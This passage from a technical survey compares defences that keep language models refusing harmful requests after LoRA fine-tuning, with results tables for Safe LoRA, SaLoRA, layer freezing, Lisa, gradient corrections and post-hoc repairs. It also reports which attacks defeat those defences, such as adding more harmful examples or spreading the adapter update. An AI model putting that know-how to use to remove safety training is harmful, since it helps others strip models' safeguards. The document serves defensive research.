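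Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, keep the adapter out of the safety-related directions, whereas Safe LoRA keeps it inside them. They run the model on about 300 harmful prompts with safe answers and record the output of each weight matrix. The 32 directions that account for most of this output form the columns of a matrix U. SaLoRA then places a fixed module between the adapter and the rest of the model:

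C_S = I − U Uᵀ

The adapter adds C_S B A *x* to the layer's output instead of B A *x* (both formulas omit LoRA's scaling constant). Whatever the values of A and B, the adapter's output has no component in those 32 directions, which are under 1% of the 4,096 in a Llama 2 7B matrix. After training, the user can multiply C_S into B, so the module doesn't slow the model down.

If the first output in the earlier example were the one most active on harmful prompts, SaLoRA would delete the 0.2 and keep the 0.9, the reverse of what Safe LoRA does. Safe LoRA finds its directions from weights and SaLoRA from activations, so the two methods don't strictly contradict each other. But they can't both rely on one well-defined safety subspace that an adapter has to stay inside.

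The fixed module makes training harder. Li, Si and colleagues therefore start A and B from strong components of the original matrix that also matter for the customer's task, and subtract what A and B initially add from the frozen weights so that the model starts out behaving as before. SaLoRA learned the task less well than ordinary LoRA without this step, but with it Llama 2 7B averaged 62.9% on eight common-sense tests at rank 16, compared with 59.2% for LoRA. The preparation took seven minutes before a three-hour training run.

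The main safety test used one pass of fine-tuning on Alpaca, a benign dataset. Afterwards, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 23.7% of test prompts with LoRA, 15.7% with Safe LoRA and 3.5% with SaLoRA. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 11.7%, 8.5% and 2.9%. The test prompts came from the same collection as the 300 used to build the module, so the experiment doesn't show how well the protection extends to unfamiliar kinds of harm.

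### Retests of these methods

Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared Safe LoRA with plain LoRA on benign data. They had no competing method to promote, whereas developers of a new method have an incentive to tune their own carefully and run older ones at default settings. For each method, they chose the version of the model with the highest accuracy on the customer's task, as a practitioner would. The table gives the change from plain LoRA to Safe LoRA in percentage points, first in accuracy and then in the share of harmful answers.

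| Training task | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | −3.1 / −4.0 | −0.7 / −3.8 | +6.3 / −1.5 | +4.8 / −1.2 |
| Science questions with reasoning | −8.0 / −2.5 | −4.1 / +3.1 | +1.5 / −5.8 | −1.8 / +4.0 |
| Multiple-choice science | −1.0 / −5.9 | 0.0 / −1.3 | −1.0 / −43.0 | +0.8 / −17.1 |
| True-or-false reading questions | −0.8 / 0.0 | −0.1 / +2.2 | −0.1 / 0.0 | −0.4 / +1.1 |

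The share of harmful answers fell in 10 of the 16 cases, rose in 4 and hardly changed in 2. Accuracy fell in 11 cases, usually by little. The two largest improvements in safety are probably exaggerated. They involve the Qwen models that had learned to answer everything with a single letter, and the safety classifier often misjudged those answers. Part of the improvement may come from more coherent answers.

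Vishnubhotla and colleagues also picked the safest Safe LoRA version for each case. It was safer than the most accurate plain LoRA version in 15 of the 16 cases, but sometimes much less accurate. Mathematics training had raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 45.9% to 68.5%, but the safest Safe LoRA version scored only 49.7%. Some of the safety gain comes from the selection itself, since they didn't look for the safest plain LoRA version.

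The CSULoRA paper contains a broader comparison, though it comes from the developers of a competing method. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues trained two small models on 19,000 examples of following detailed instructions and 1,000 harmful examples. They counted a harmful request as answered if the reply contained no refusal phrase.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B: harmful requests answered | Llama 3.2 3B: task accuracy | Gemma 3 4B: harmful requests answered | Gemma 3 4B: task accuracy |
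|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2.7% | 73.6% | 2.5% | 76.5% |
| LoRA | 60.6% | 83.0% | 48.9% | 84.4% |
| Safe LoRA | 62.1% | 80.9% | 4.0% | 85.1% |
| SPLoRA | 52.3% | 81.2% | 50.2% | 86.8% |
| SaLoRA | 40.6% | 81.6% | 54.6% | 85.0% |
| AlignGuard-LoRA | 71.5% | 81.8% | 49.2% | 84.4% |
| CSULoRA | 1.7% | 79.2% | 1.4% | 85.8% |

Of the methods in the table, only CSULoRA protected both models. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues also tested RESTA, which adds a safety correction to the fine-tuned model's weights. With RESTA, Llama answered 5.2% of harmful requests and Gemma 6.5%, but both models did worse on the task than before fine-tuning. CSULoRA kept all of the improvement in task accuracy on Gemma and about 60% of it on Llama. These results come from CSULoRA's developers, who used a single training run per model and left the other methods at their default or recommended settings,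 so the ranking could change with tuning.

With the same threshold of 0.5, Safe LoRA gave almost complete protection on one model and none on the other. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues also tried 0.35, the value from the original experiments, but it altered very few matrices and made almost no difference. A provider would have to find a new threshold for each model, and perhaps for each customer's data, by testing the fine-tuned model for harmful answers. That removes much of the advantage of a method that needs no data.

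Li, Liu and colleagues retested SaLoRA for their 2026 survey of fine-tuning security. They first trained Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B for one pass over 5,000 benign Alpaca examples. SaLoRA left both models refusing 99% of harmful requests, but plain LoRA did nearly as well, at 95% for Llama and 99% for Qwen. Llama had refused only 82% before any fine-tuning. SaLoRA therefore did no harm in this test, but plain LoRA caused little damage for it to prevent.

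They then included 250 harmful examples among the 5,000. With plain LoRA, the models answered 96% and 94% of harmful requests, and with SaLoRA they still answered 84% and 88%. SaLoRA blocks 32 directions in each matrix and leaves thousands open, so harmful training data can evidently suppress refusals through the others. SaLoRA may be useful to a customer with clean data, but not to a provider that has to accept data from strangers.

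### Freezing the layers that matter for refusals

A provider could instead freeze whole layers and train only the rest on the customer's data. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six safety-trained models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

They began by locating the damage. After fine-tuning each model with LoRA on 100 harmful examples, they ran the original and the damaged model on the same text. At every token, they replaced the damaged model's activations at one layer with those of the original. When they did this at an early layer, the remaining layers still produced a harmful answer. Refusals suddenly returned when they did it at a deeper layer, about layer 15 to 17 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. The later layers had been fine-tuned too, but the model refused normally when these layers received the original activations, which suggested that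 the important damage was in the earlier layers.

Lee and colleagues then froze every layer up to that depth and repeated the training on the original model. The table gives the results over three runs per model. The last two columns show how many answers Llama Guard rated unsafe.

| Model | Layers frozen | Refusals before training | Refusals after training, layers frozen | Unsafe answers, nothing frozen | Unsafe answers, layers frozen |
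|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 of 32 | 92–96% | 0–1% | 94–98% | 89–92% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 16 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–3% | 89–94% | 53–74% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 17 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–2% | 84–94% | 49–72% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 21 of 40 | 99–100% | 0–1% | 89–95% | 23–63% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 32 of 48 | 97–99% | 0% | 92–98% | 65–84% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 40 of 48 | 91–93% | 0–1% | 87–96% | 70–86% |

Freezing preserved almost no refusals on any model, but it made the answers less harmful, which counting refusal phrases would not show. The share of answers that contained no refusal phrase but that Llama Guard classified as safe rose from 7% to 30%, and two thirds of these included a legal or ethical warning. In one case, the model repeated the request and added that it was illegal and unethical. Even so, about half or more of the answers on most of the models were unsafe.

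The defence worked much better against a few harmful examples. When Lee and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on five, its refusal rate fell to 0–5% with nothing frozen but stayed at 91–96% with the lower layers frozen. Freezing the same number of layers at the top of the model kept the rate at only 16–24%, so the position of the frozen layers mattered. Llama's protection held at ten examples but had collapsed by 25. At 25, OLMo 2 7B still kept nearly all its refusals, while Tulu and Qwen kept some.

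In the experiment closest to a provider's situation, Lee and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 100 examples, five of them harmful. With the lower layers frozen, the model refused 74–92% of harmful requests, compared with 0–10% without freezing, and it learned the customer's task almost as well. With 15 harmful examples, it refused only 8–14% even with those layers frozen. Freezing can protect a customer whose data contains a few harmful examples by accident, but an attacker can defeat it by adding more.

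This result doesn't show protection against every dataset that is 5% harmful. Five percent of 100 examples is five, whereas the retest of SaLoRA used 250 harmful examples out of 5,000. Lee and colleagues didn't test whether the number or the percentage matters more. But the number did affect their results with purely harmful data, so a provider should not assume that a limit found on a small dataset applies to a large one.

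An earlier, similar defence called safely partial-parameter fine-tuning freezes a band of middle layers during full fine-tuning. The original tests covered training on backdoor data and ordinary instructions, but not on openly harmful examples. Lee and colleagues froze the published bands in four models and trained the remaining layers on 100 harmful examples. Refusal rates fell from more than 92% to at most 19%, and freezing the same number of layers elsewhere gave about the same protection.

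### The damage can move

Lee and colleagues repeated their search for the damage in the models with frozen layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, refusals had returned at layer 15 when nothing was frozen. When they froze the first 18 layers, refusals returned only at layer 27 or 28. When they froze just the first six, refusals still returned at layer 15. Harmful training seems to affect the middle layers unless they are frozen, in which case it works through later layers.

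Fine-tuning can reduce refusals by many other routes. Training only the four lowest layers reduced the refusal rate to at most 32% on all six models, and at least half of the answers were unsafe. Protecting a band of middle layers would not prevent this. Training a single layer at the top reduced the refusal rate to 13% or less on four models, while the two OLMo models kept at least 66% of their refusals. With only one layer trained, Qwen rarely refused but also gave almost no unsafe answers, another case where the refusal rate and the share of unsafe answers disagree.

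In these experiments, restoring the activations at a particular layer restores refusals. But protecting the layers below it may not preserve refusals, because a new round of training can suppress them elsewhere in the model.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether harmful training destroys a model's ability to recognise harmful requests. They trained a simple classifier on the original model's activations to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, then applied it to the models after harmful training. The classifier still scored a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one in 75% to 99.5% of cases, depending on the model, layer and training run. But all the scores had shifted, so the old cut-off between harmful and harmless often no longer worked.

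As part of the reasoning behind SaLoRA, Li, Si and colleagues trained a similar classifier, whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points after LoRA fine-tuning. They concluded that changes in these activations disabled the model's safety mechanism, but a shift in the scores could produce the same drop without any loss of information. The base versions of three models, which had never received safety training, separated the prompts almost as well as the safety-trained versions. Much of a model's ability to recognise harm therefore comes from pre-training, and a defence can preserve that ability without preserving refusals.

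### Projection or simple shrinking?

Lee and colleagues tried two ways of correcting a finished adapter. One splits each update into independent components and removes the two largest. After short harmful training runs on the attention matrices, removing them restored the refusal rate to 76–100% on four models. Removing two random components instead gave a refusal rate of at most 26%.

How well the repair worked depended on the training settings. On Llama 3.1 8B, it recovered 99% of the original refusal rate in the standard test, 74% when the adapter also covered the feedforward matrices, and 35% when training made eight passes over the data instead of three. Neither change was meant to evade the defence. An attack that deliberately spread the update over more components defeated the repair completely. A detector that measured how concentrated the update was could spot that attack, but it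 caught only 3 of the 14 cases in which the repair failed, because most of the others looked like ordinary fine-tuning.

Correcting the adapter can also remove what the customer wanted. On mixed data, Lee and colleagues removed just enough components to restore refusals. The models kept 98% of their improvement in predicting the reference answers but only 28% of their improvement in writing answers that resembled them, so whether the correction succeeded depends on the measure. A related repair, which adds the original model's refusal direction back into the activations, raised one Qwen model's refusal rate to 98% but also made it refuse 66% of plainly harmless requests.

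They also tried a variant of Safe LoRA on Llama 3.1 8B, with adapters trained on 100 harmful examples. To test whether the alignment directions mattered, they compared the variant with a control that shrank each update to the same size but left its direction unchanged. The table gives the share of harmful requests refused.

| | Long training, all large matrices | Short training, attention only | Attack that spreads the update |
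|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Projection, threshold 0.5 | 0–4% | 0% | 2–6% |
| Projection, threshold 0.7 | 52–80% | 6–12% | 94–98% |
| Projection of every matrix | 88–96% | 80–94% | 94–98% |
| Shrinking to the same size | 48–78% | 28–70% | 94–98% |

Against ordinary harmful training, projection worked better than shrinking, so the difference between the chat and base weights contains some useful information about safety. But shrinking alone produced much of the recovery, and all of it against the attack in the last column. That attack targeted the removal of large components, so these results don't show how well projection would withstand an attack designed to evade it.

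The strongest projection shrank the update to 8–17% of its original size. This loses nothing useful when the training data is entirely harmful, as it was here, but a paying customer would probably lose much of what the adapter had learned. At a threshold of 0.5, the default in Safe LoRA's published software, the projection left more of the update and restored almost no refusals.

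## Changing the data or the objective, and repairing the model afterwards

Besides restricting the adapter to certain directions or layers, whoever runs the training can screen the data, add refusals to it, change the loss that training minimises, or repair the finished model. Most of these defences need a set of safety examples, usually harmful requests paired with refusals, and they differ in how they use it.

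### Filtering the data and adding refusals

The most direct defence is to run a classifier over the customer's examples and drop the ones it flags. If the classifier is as large as the model being fine-tuned, this takes about half the compute of one epoch of LoRA training, because it needs only the forward pass.

*Lisa* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested filtering on Llama 2 7B with 5,000 training examples, a mixture of film reviews and harmful answers. When 10% of the examples were harmful, filtering lowered the harmfulness score from 46.2% to 35.0% and left accuracy on the reviews at about 95%. When half were harmful, the score fell only from 46.2% to 41.2%. The classifier misses 7.7% of harmful examples, so about 190 of the 2,500 would have stayed in the data, and fewer than that removed refusals in the 2023 experiments. The same classifier also scored the finished models' answers,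 so harmful content it misses could pass both the filter and the test.

People can evade checks that look at one example at a time, and harmless examples that weaken refusals pass content filters anyway, as *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* points out.

Other filters use the model being trained. ForgetFilter relies on models forgetting harmful examples more readily than harmless ones. It collects statistics from a first training run, removes the suspicious examples and trains again on the rest, which adds a second fine-tuning run for every customer. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) evaluates the parts of an answer separately instead of keeping or dropping whole examples, because a single answer can contain both safe and harmful passages. It then trains more strongly on the safe parts.

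A provider can also add refusals to the customer's data. According to *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Bianchi and colleagues found that a few hundred safety examples were enough to make a model safer. *Recent Advances in Attack and Defense Approaches of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that the model remained as useful as before. Adding 300 examples to a dataset of 10,000 lengthens training by about 3%.

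Mixing in refusals works less well when the customer's data contains harmful answers, because the two sets of examples teach opposite responses to similar requests. In tests by Huang and colleagues, a mixing method called VLGuard lowered the harmfulness score from 51.6% to 43.9% when 10% of the data was harmful. The model had scored about 34% without any harmful data, so mixing undid less than half of the damage. The quality of the refusals may also matter. Farn, Su and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* that the data from a model's original safety training is usually better than any substitute, but that outsiders can rarely get it. A provider fine-tuning its own model therefore has an advantage over someone fine-tuning open weights.

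### Alternating between safety data and customer data

Lisa keeps the two kinds of data apart. It trains on safety examples for a while, switches to the customer's examples, and repeats the cycle. In each phase, it also penalises the model for moving away from the point where the previous phase ended. If *f* is the loss on the safety data and *h* the loss on the customer's data, one cycle consists of

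safety phase: reduce f(w) + (ρ/2) ‖w − wₜ‖², which gives w̃ₜ₊₁

customer phase: reduce h(w) + (ρ/2) ‖w − w̃ₜ₊₁‖², which gives wₜ₊₁

Here *w* denotes the trained weights, and ρ sets the strength of the penalty, known as a proximal term. By default, Lisa takes 100 steps in the safety phase and 900 in the customer phase. Huang and colleagues added the penalty because alternating between the two phases alone worked poorly with so few safety steps. The model drifted too far during the customer phase for the safety phase to bring it back.

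The table gives results for Llama 2 7B trained on 5,000 examples. Each cell contains the harmfulness score, followed by accuracy on film reviews.

| | No harmful data | 10% harmful | 30% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 34.6% / 95.3% | 51.6% / 95.0% | 53.6% / 95.3% |
| Refusals mixed in (VLGuard) | 33.8% / 95.6% | 43.9% / 95.2% | 49.3% / 95.5% |
| Alternation without the penalty | 34.3% / 95.5% | 49.0% / 95.2% | 50.6% / 95.2% |
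| Penalty without safety data | 31.4% / 88.2% | 32.3% / 87.3% | 34.1% / 85.0% |
| Lisa | 34.9% / 95.1% | 40.2% / 94.8% | 43.6% / 94.0% |

The penalty alone gave the lowest harmfulness by keeping the model near its starting point, but accuracy fell by seven to ten points on a task with one-word answers. Lisa gives up some of that protection so that the model can learn. On school mathematics with 10% harmful data, it lowered Llama 2's harmfulness from 52.3% to 36.8%, but also its accuracy from 22.1% to 17.9%. Mistral 7B's harmfulness fell from 46.9% to 36.7%, and its accuracy rose from 24.3% to 28.0%.

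Lisa adds little overhead. It made training 8% slower and used 3 GB more memory, mostly to store the weights from the previous phase. It also works well with filtering. When half the data was harmful, using both lowered the harmfulness score to 33.7%, compared with 41.2% for filtering alone.

### Protecting the opening of an answer

Two methods change the loss so that fine-tuning has less effect on the words that begin a refusal. Qi and colleagues proposed one of them after finding that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens. Let π be the model in training and π₀ the same model before fine-tuning. For each token of a training answer, they compare the two probabilities:

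Δₜ = log [ π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / π₀(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ]

The loss is then

loss = − Σₜ (2/βₜ) log σ(βₜ Δₜ)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The gradient for each token equals the ordinary gradient multiplied by 2σ(−βₜΔₜ). This factor is 1 at the start, when the two models agree, and shrinks as the token becomes more likely than it was originally. A larger βₜ makes it shrink faster. Qi and colleagues use larger values for the first five tokens than for the rest.

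Suppose that fine-tuning has raised the probability of a compliant opening word from 0.001 to 0.01. With βₜ = 2, the factor has fallen to 0.02, so further similar examples barely change that word's probability. With βₜ = 0.1, the factor is still 0.89. The model can therefore learn the content of new answers while its opening words stay close to the original ones. The method needs no safety data, and computing π₀ takes only one pass of the original model over the training answers. However, it also slows fine-tuning for customers with a legitimate reason to change how answers begin, such as needing a fixed report format.

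Bach and Tran (2026), in *Guardrails in Logit Space*, protect particular words instead of positions. Their method, safety token regularization, picks a few words that are typical of refusals ("I", "cannot" and "can't") and tries to keep the model's raw scores for them unchanged throughout each training example:

loss = task loss + λ · (1/T) Σₜ Σₖ (ℓₜₖ − ℓ⁰ₜₖ)²

Here ℓₜₖ is the score of the *k*-th protected word at position *t*, ℓ⁰ₜₖ is the original model's score for it, and T is the length of the example. The original scores never change, so a provider could compute them before training with one forward pass over the data.

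After one pass over the benign Alpaca dataset with rank-16 adapters, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 23.7% of test prompts with ordinary LoRA and 2.9% when the method protected only the word "I". For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 13.8% and 3.1%. SaLoRA had achieved similar results. The method also withstood training on 100 purely harmful examples:

| Harmful answers | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
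|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0% | 12.7% |
| Ordinary LoRA | 62.3% | 47.3% |
| "I" protected | 0% | 13.5% |
| "cannot" protected | 0% | 7.7% |
| Both protected | not reported | 4.0% |

These results are striking for such a simple penalty, but only its developers have produced them. The experiment with harmful data also included no useful task, so a penalty strong enough to stop the model from learning anything would have done just as well. Bach and Tran measured usefulness separately, on common-sense questions. Average accuracy at rank 16 was 67.8% with the penalty and 66.8% without it. At rank 32, it was 67.5% with the penalty and 50.8% without it. The drop in ordinary LoRA's accuracy at the higher rank suggests that its training was unstable, so the rank 32 comparison probably overstates the penalty's benefit.

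They also chose λ separately for each dataset, larger for risky data and smaller for benign data, but a provider often doesn't know which kind it has received. The penalty constrains only the scores of refusal words, so the model can still choose a compliant opening if that opening's score rises far enough. Bach and Tran say that constraints on tokens may not be enough for full protection.

### Correcting the gradient

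SafeGrad, a method from 2025, computes two gradients at every step, one from the customer's data and one from safety examples. The safety gradient comes from the KL divergence between the current model and the original one, so following it brings the model's predictions on those examples back towards the original. If the two gradients conflict, meaning that their product g_task · g_safe is negative, SafeGrad removes the conflicting part of the customer's gradient:

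g′_task = g_task − (g_task · g_safe / ‖g_safe‖²) g_safe

For example, if g_safe is (1, 0) and g_task is (−2, 3), the corrected gradient is (0, 3), so the model can still learn whatever doesn't conflict with the safety examples.

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, intervene only when the model is about to exceed a fixed limit. They argue that defences usually control the average loss on safety examples, which can stay low while a few examples get much worse. If 95 of 100 refusals are unaffected and the loss on each of the other five rises by 2, the average rises by only 0.1. They therefore want to limit how many examples get worse. Let Δℓᵢ be the rise in loss on the *i*-th safety example since fine-tuning began. The condition, known as a chance constraint, is

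share of safety examples with Δℓᵢ > τ is at most α

A count of examples has no useful gradient, so they replace it with a stricter condition that does:

g(θ) = average of max(1 + β(Δℓᵢ − τ), 0) − α ≤ 0

The training program then moves the weights in the direction

d = −∇L − λ∇g, with λ = max(0, (κg − ∇g · ∇L) / ‖∇g‖²)

where L is the customer's loss. If an ordinary step respects the limit, λ is zero and the step goes ahead unchanged. Otherwise, the formula gives the smallest correction that respects it. Entesari and Fazlyab set κ to one over the learning rate, so when the model has exceeded the limit, a single step aims to bring it all the way back.

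In the main tests, τ was 0.1, β was 10 and α was 0.05. With these values, 1 + β(Δℓᵢ − τ) simplifies to 10Δℓᵢ, and the condition limits the average rise in loss, with improvements counted as zero, to at most 0.005. This ensures that no more than 5% of the safety examples get worse by over 0.1. But it is still a limit on an average, and the correction gives the worst cases no extra weight. It differs from the usual kind in that improvements on some examples can't make up for losses on others, and the limit is very tight.

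Entesari and Fazlyab compared their method with several others on three models, each trained with LoRA on 1,000 examples, half of them harmful. The comparison is also an outside test of Lisa and SafeGrad, although by the developers of a competing method. The table gives the share of harmful answers, followed by accuracy on school mathematics. The last column gives training time relative to ordinary LoRA, measured on the smallest model.

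| | Qwen 3.5 4B | Qwen 3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.0% / 28.0% | 43.4% / 38.0% | 55.3% / 18.5% | |
| After added safety training | 35.0% / 17.0% | 54.6% / 25.0% | 78.6% / 17.5% | |
| Ordinary LoRA | 63.7% / 63.3% | 68.1% / 30.0% | 89.4% / 35.5% | 1.0 |
| Lisa | 53.2% / 29.0% | 62.2% / 51.7% | 84.8% / 42.7% | 1.0 |
| SafeGrad | 49.5% / 54.2% | 61.3% / 31.7% | 82.4% / 35.8% | 2.4 |
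| AsFT | 34.8% / 13.8% | 52.9% / 23.5% | 79.6% / 20.5% | 3.7 |
| Chance constraint | 36.0% / 26.7% | 54.8% / 32.5% | 79.4% / 26.8% | 2.0 |

The chance constraint and AsFT both kept harmfulness close to its level before the customer's training on all three models. However, the models trained with AsFT learned almost no mathematics, although AsFT had given better task performance than ordinary LoRA in its developers' tests. With the chance constraint, the smallest model reached 26.7% accuracy in mathematics, compared with 63.3% without it. On film reviews, the constraint lowered the same model's accuracy by less than two points and its share of harmful answers from 54.6% to 34.0%.

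SafeGrad was somewhat less safe than the chance constraint but let the model learn the task much better, so it may be the better choice when little of the data is harmful. When 5% of the examples were harmful, the smallest model gave harmful answers to 41.5% of requests and solved 62.3% of the problems with SafeGrad, compared with 38.6% and 39.5% with the chance constraint. SafeGrad needed 26 GB of memory, compared with 16.7 GB for the chance constraint and 14.5 GB for ordinary LoRA.

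The starting points make these results less reassuring. Entesari and Fazlyab first gave each model extra safety training, which made harmful answers more common in two of the three. Keeping Llama at 79% preserves an already unsafe model. The limit also failed to preserve safety when they started from a safer version of Qwen 3.5 4B, prepared with the first stage of Antibody. Its share of harmful answers rose from 20.4% to between 34.7% and 37.8%, depending on the task. The loss on a fixed set of refusals evidently doesn't capture everything that makes a model safe.

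The comparison probably also understates Lisa's effectiveness. Entesari and Fazlyab set its penalty ρ to 0.01, but the default in Lisa's paper is 1, and in the original tests a penalty of 0.01 worked no better than no penalty. They also trained for only a tenth as long as in the original tests, so Lisa ran for about two cycles instead of twenty.

### Choosing gentler training settings

A provider may not need a special loss function for benign data. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) attributes much of the decline in safety to poor choices of learning rate, batch size and number of steps. With better choices, the share of harmful requests that models answered after benign fine-tuning fell from 16% to about 5%, and the models performed as well as before on the customer's task. The experiments used Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B and counted refusals by searching for typical phrases.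 Good settings add nothing to the cost of a training run, but finding them takes some trial runs.

*Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* also proposes keeping a moving average of the weights during training:

θ_avg ← μ θ_avg + (1 − μ) θ

With μ close to 1, the average follows the trained weights slowly and smooths out abrupt changes. Averaging requires no safety data, only memory for a second copy of the trained weights.

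In other experiments, changing the training settings had a large effect in Qi and colleagues' tests on benign data but little in Taraghi and colleagues'. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024) reports more harm after training with batches of 10 or 20 examples than with batches of 50. The researchers trained on 100 harmless mathematics examples that they had selected for their similarity to harmful ones. That selection method favours small batches, so the size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary data.

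A low learning rate doesn't protect a model against harmful data. Huang and colleagues used one in all their tests of Lisa, and the harmfulness score still rose from 34.6% to 51.6% when 10% of the examples were harmful. According to *Recent Advances in Attack and Defense Approaches of Large Language Models*, defences applied before or during fine-tuning fail when the learning rate is high or training makes many passes over the data. A provider that uses such a defence should therefore also limit the learning rate and the number of passes.

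### Repairing the finished model

A repair doesn't depend on how the model was fine-tuned, so a provider can apply it to any finished model. Antidote (ICML 2025), from Lisa's developers, assumes that certain weights are responsible for harmful answers. It runs the fine-tuned model on harmful examples, scores each weight by its size and the strength of the activations it receives, and sets the highest-scoring weights to zero. This takes one pass over a small dataset and no further training. Useful answers may get worse if they depend on some of the same weights.

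Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, change the adapter in a way that should make harmful answers less likely but hardly affect the customer's task. They compute

Δθ = H⁻¹ ∇L_harm

where ∇L_harm is the direction in which the loss on harmful examples rises fastest. H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the loss on the customer's data curves as the parameters change. Suppose that two parameters affect harmful answers equally, but the customer's loss curves a hundred times as sharply along the first. Multiplying by H⁻¹ then makes the change to the first parameter a hundredth as large as the change to the second.

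The full Hessian is too large to compute, so the method estimates it from how the gradient changes over a few trial steps. The estimate uses 256 harmful prompts and some of the customer's data, and the repair uses 50 more harmful prompts. The method repeats the whole procedure three times.

In the main test, Bach and colleagues fine-tuned three models with rank-32 adapters on Dolly, which contains no harmful data. The table gives the share of harmful answers, followed by the loss on Dolly, where lower is better.

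| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1.4% / 1.9 | 0% / 3.6 | 0% / 2.5 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 25.5% / 1.2 | 24.7% / 1.2 | 21.4% / 1.1 |
| SaLoRA | 8.1% / 1.2 | 3.4% / 1.2 | 0% / 1.1 |
| LoRA with restoration | 3.0% / 1.3 | 1.5% / 1.4 | 0% / 1.3 |

The repaired models kept roughly 85–90% of what they had learned from Dolly, measured by the loss. Their accuracy on school mathematics also rose, from 60.2% to 75.1% for Qwen, close to its 76.4% before fine-tuning. The test prompts came from a different collection than the repair prompts, which made the test harder than the one used for SaLoRA. The repair was less complete after full fine-tuning, where it lowered the share of harmful answers from 52.0% to 22.5% for Llama 2 and from 42.0% to 10.5% for Llama 3.1.

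The restored refusals were also weaker than the originals. Given the first four tokens of a compliant answer, the repaired Llama 3.1 gave harmful answers to 63.0% of requests, compared with 47.4% before fine-tuning and 78.4% after ordinary LoRA.

Bach and colleagues argue that the method works because fine-tuning leaves the safety mechanism largely in place. Their evidence is that the losses on 330 harmful instructions before and after LoRA fine-tuning correlated at 0.99 or higher. But the same fine-tuned models answered about a quarter of harmful requests, so a high correlation doesn't mean that refusals are intact. A higher loss on harmful examples doesn't explain the restored refusals either, because a simpler method raised it to 25.9, compared with 15.5 for the restoration, and the model still gave harmful answers to 24.5% of requests.

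Part of the effect may come from shrinking the adapter. Each round of the repair also subtracts a small fraction of every adapter parameter, which moves the model back towards the original. Lee and colleagues found that shrinking alone can restore many refusals, so comparing the repair with shrinking alone would show how much the curvature contributes.

The repair is fairly slow and memory-intensive relative to the short training run it follows. Bach and colleagues report 18.5 minutes on one H100 GPU, compared with 14.3 for ordinary LoRA, but they also report about seven minutes for each of the three rounds, which makes 21 minutes for the repair alone. The repair needs 49 GB of memory, more than twice as much as the training. All the results come from the method's developers, and none involve a customer dataset containing harmful examples.

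Merging is much simpler. Farn and colleagues combine the weights from before and after fine-tuning, which in its plainest form is a weighted average:

θ_merged = (1 − m) θ_original + m θ_tuned

Averaging the fine-tuned model's weights with the original model's requires no safety data, no harmful data and almost no computation. For a LoRA adapter, giving the fine-tuned weights a share *m* of the average is the same as multiplying the adapter by *m*, which is the shrinking that Lee and colleagues tested. They restored refusals after harmful training by shrinking the adapter drastically, but a milder merge may be enough after benign fine-tuning, which does less damage. The provider has to test both safety and task performance to find a suitable *m*.

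A provider can also add weights meant to make the model safer. RESTA adds a safety vector to the weights after fine-tuning. TA-LoRA, which *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (2026) evaluates, merges a safety adapter into the model as part of its training for a new field.

### A refusal adapter as a safety patch

LoRA may make it practical to repeat safety training after each customer's fine-tuning job, which providers usually avoid. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained three chat models on 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe answers. They compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on the same data and on that data mixed with 12,000 general examples. The table gives the jailbreak success rate on a separate test, then accuracy on difficult mathematics problems.

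| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40.1% / 71.2% | 18.3% / 45.8% | 56.7% / 10.0% |
| Full fine-tuning, safety data only | 0.1% / 60.4% | 0.1% / 32.6% | 0% / 0.4% |
| Full fine-tuning, mixed data | 16.3% / 61.4% | 15.3% / 42.0% | 29.4% / 14.4% |
| LoRA, safety data only | 7.8% / 70.2% | 0.5% / 45.6% | 7.2% / 12.6% |

Full fine-tuning on safety data alone stopped nearly all jailbreaks but badly damaged two of the models. Mou and colleagues found that models trained this way often refused harmless requests, and Llama's score on a test of general knowledge fell from 54.5% to 9.3%. With LoRA, Llama scored 53.5%, and Mistral's score fell from 56.8% to 53.4%.

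A developer can also add patches as new jailbreaks appear. When Mou and colleagues divided the jailbreaks into three groups and trained on each in turn, the success rate on Llama fell from 18.3% to 10.8%, then 5.8%, then 1.5%, while its mathematics score stayed at about 46%. By the earlier arithmetic, training a 7B model for one pass over 4,000 examples of 500 tokens each takes 8 to 30 minutes on an A100 and costs at most about a dollar.

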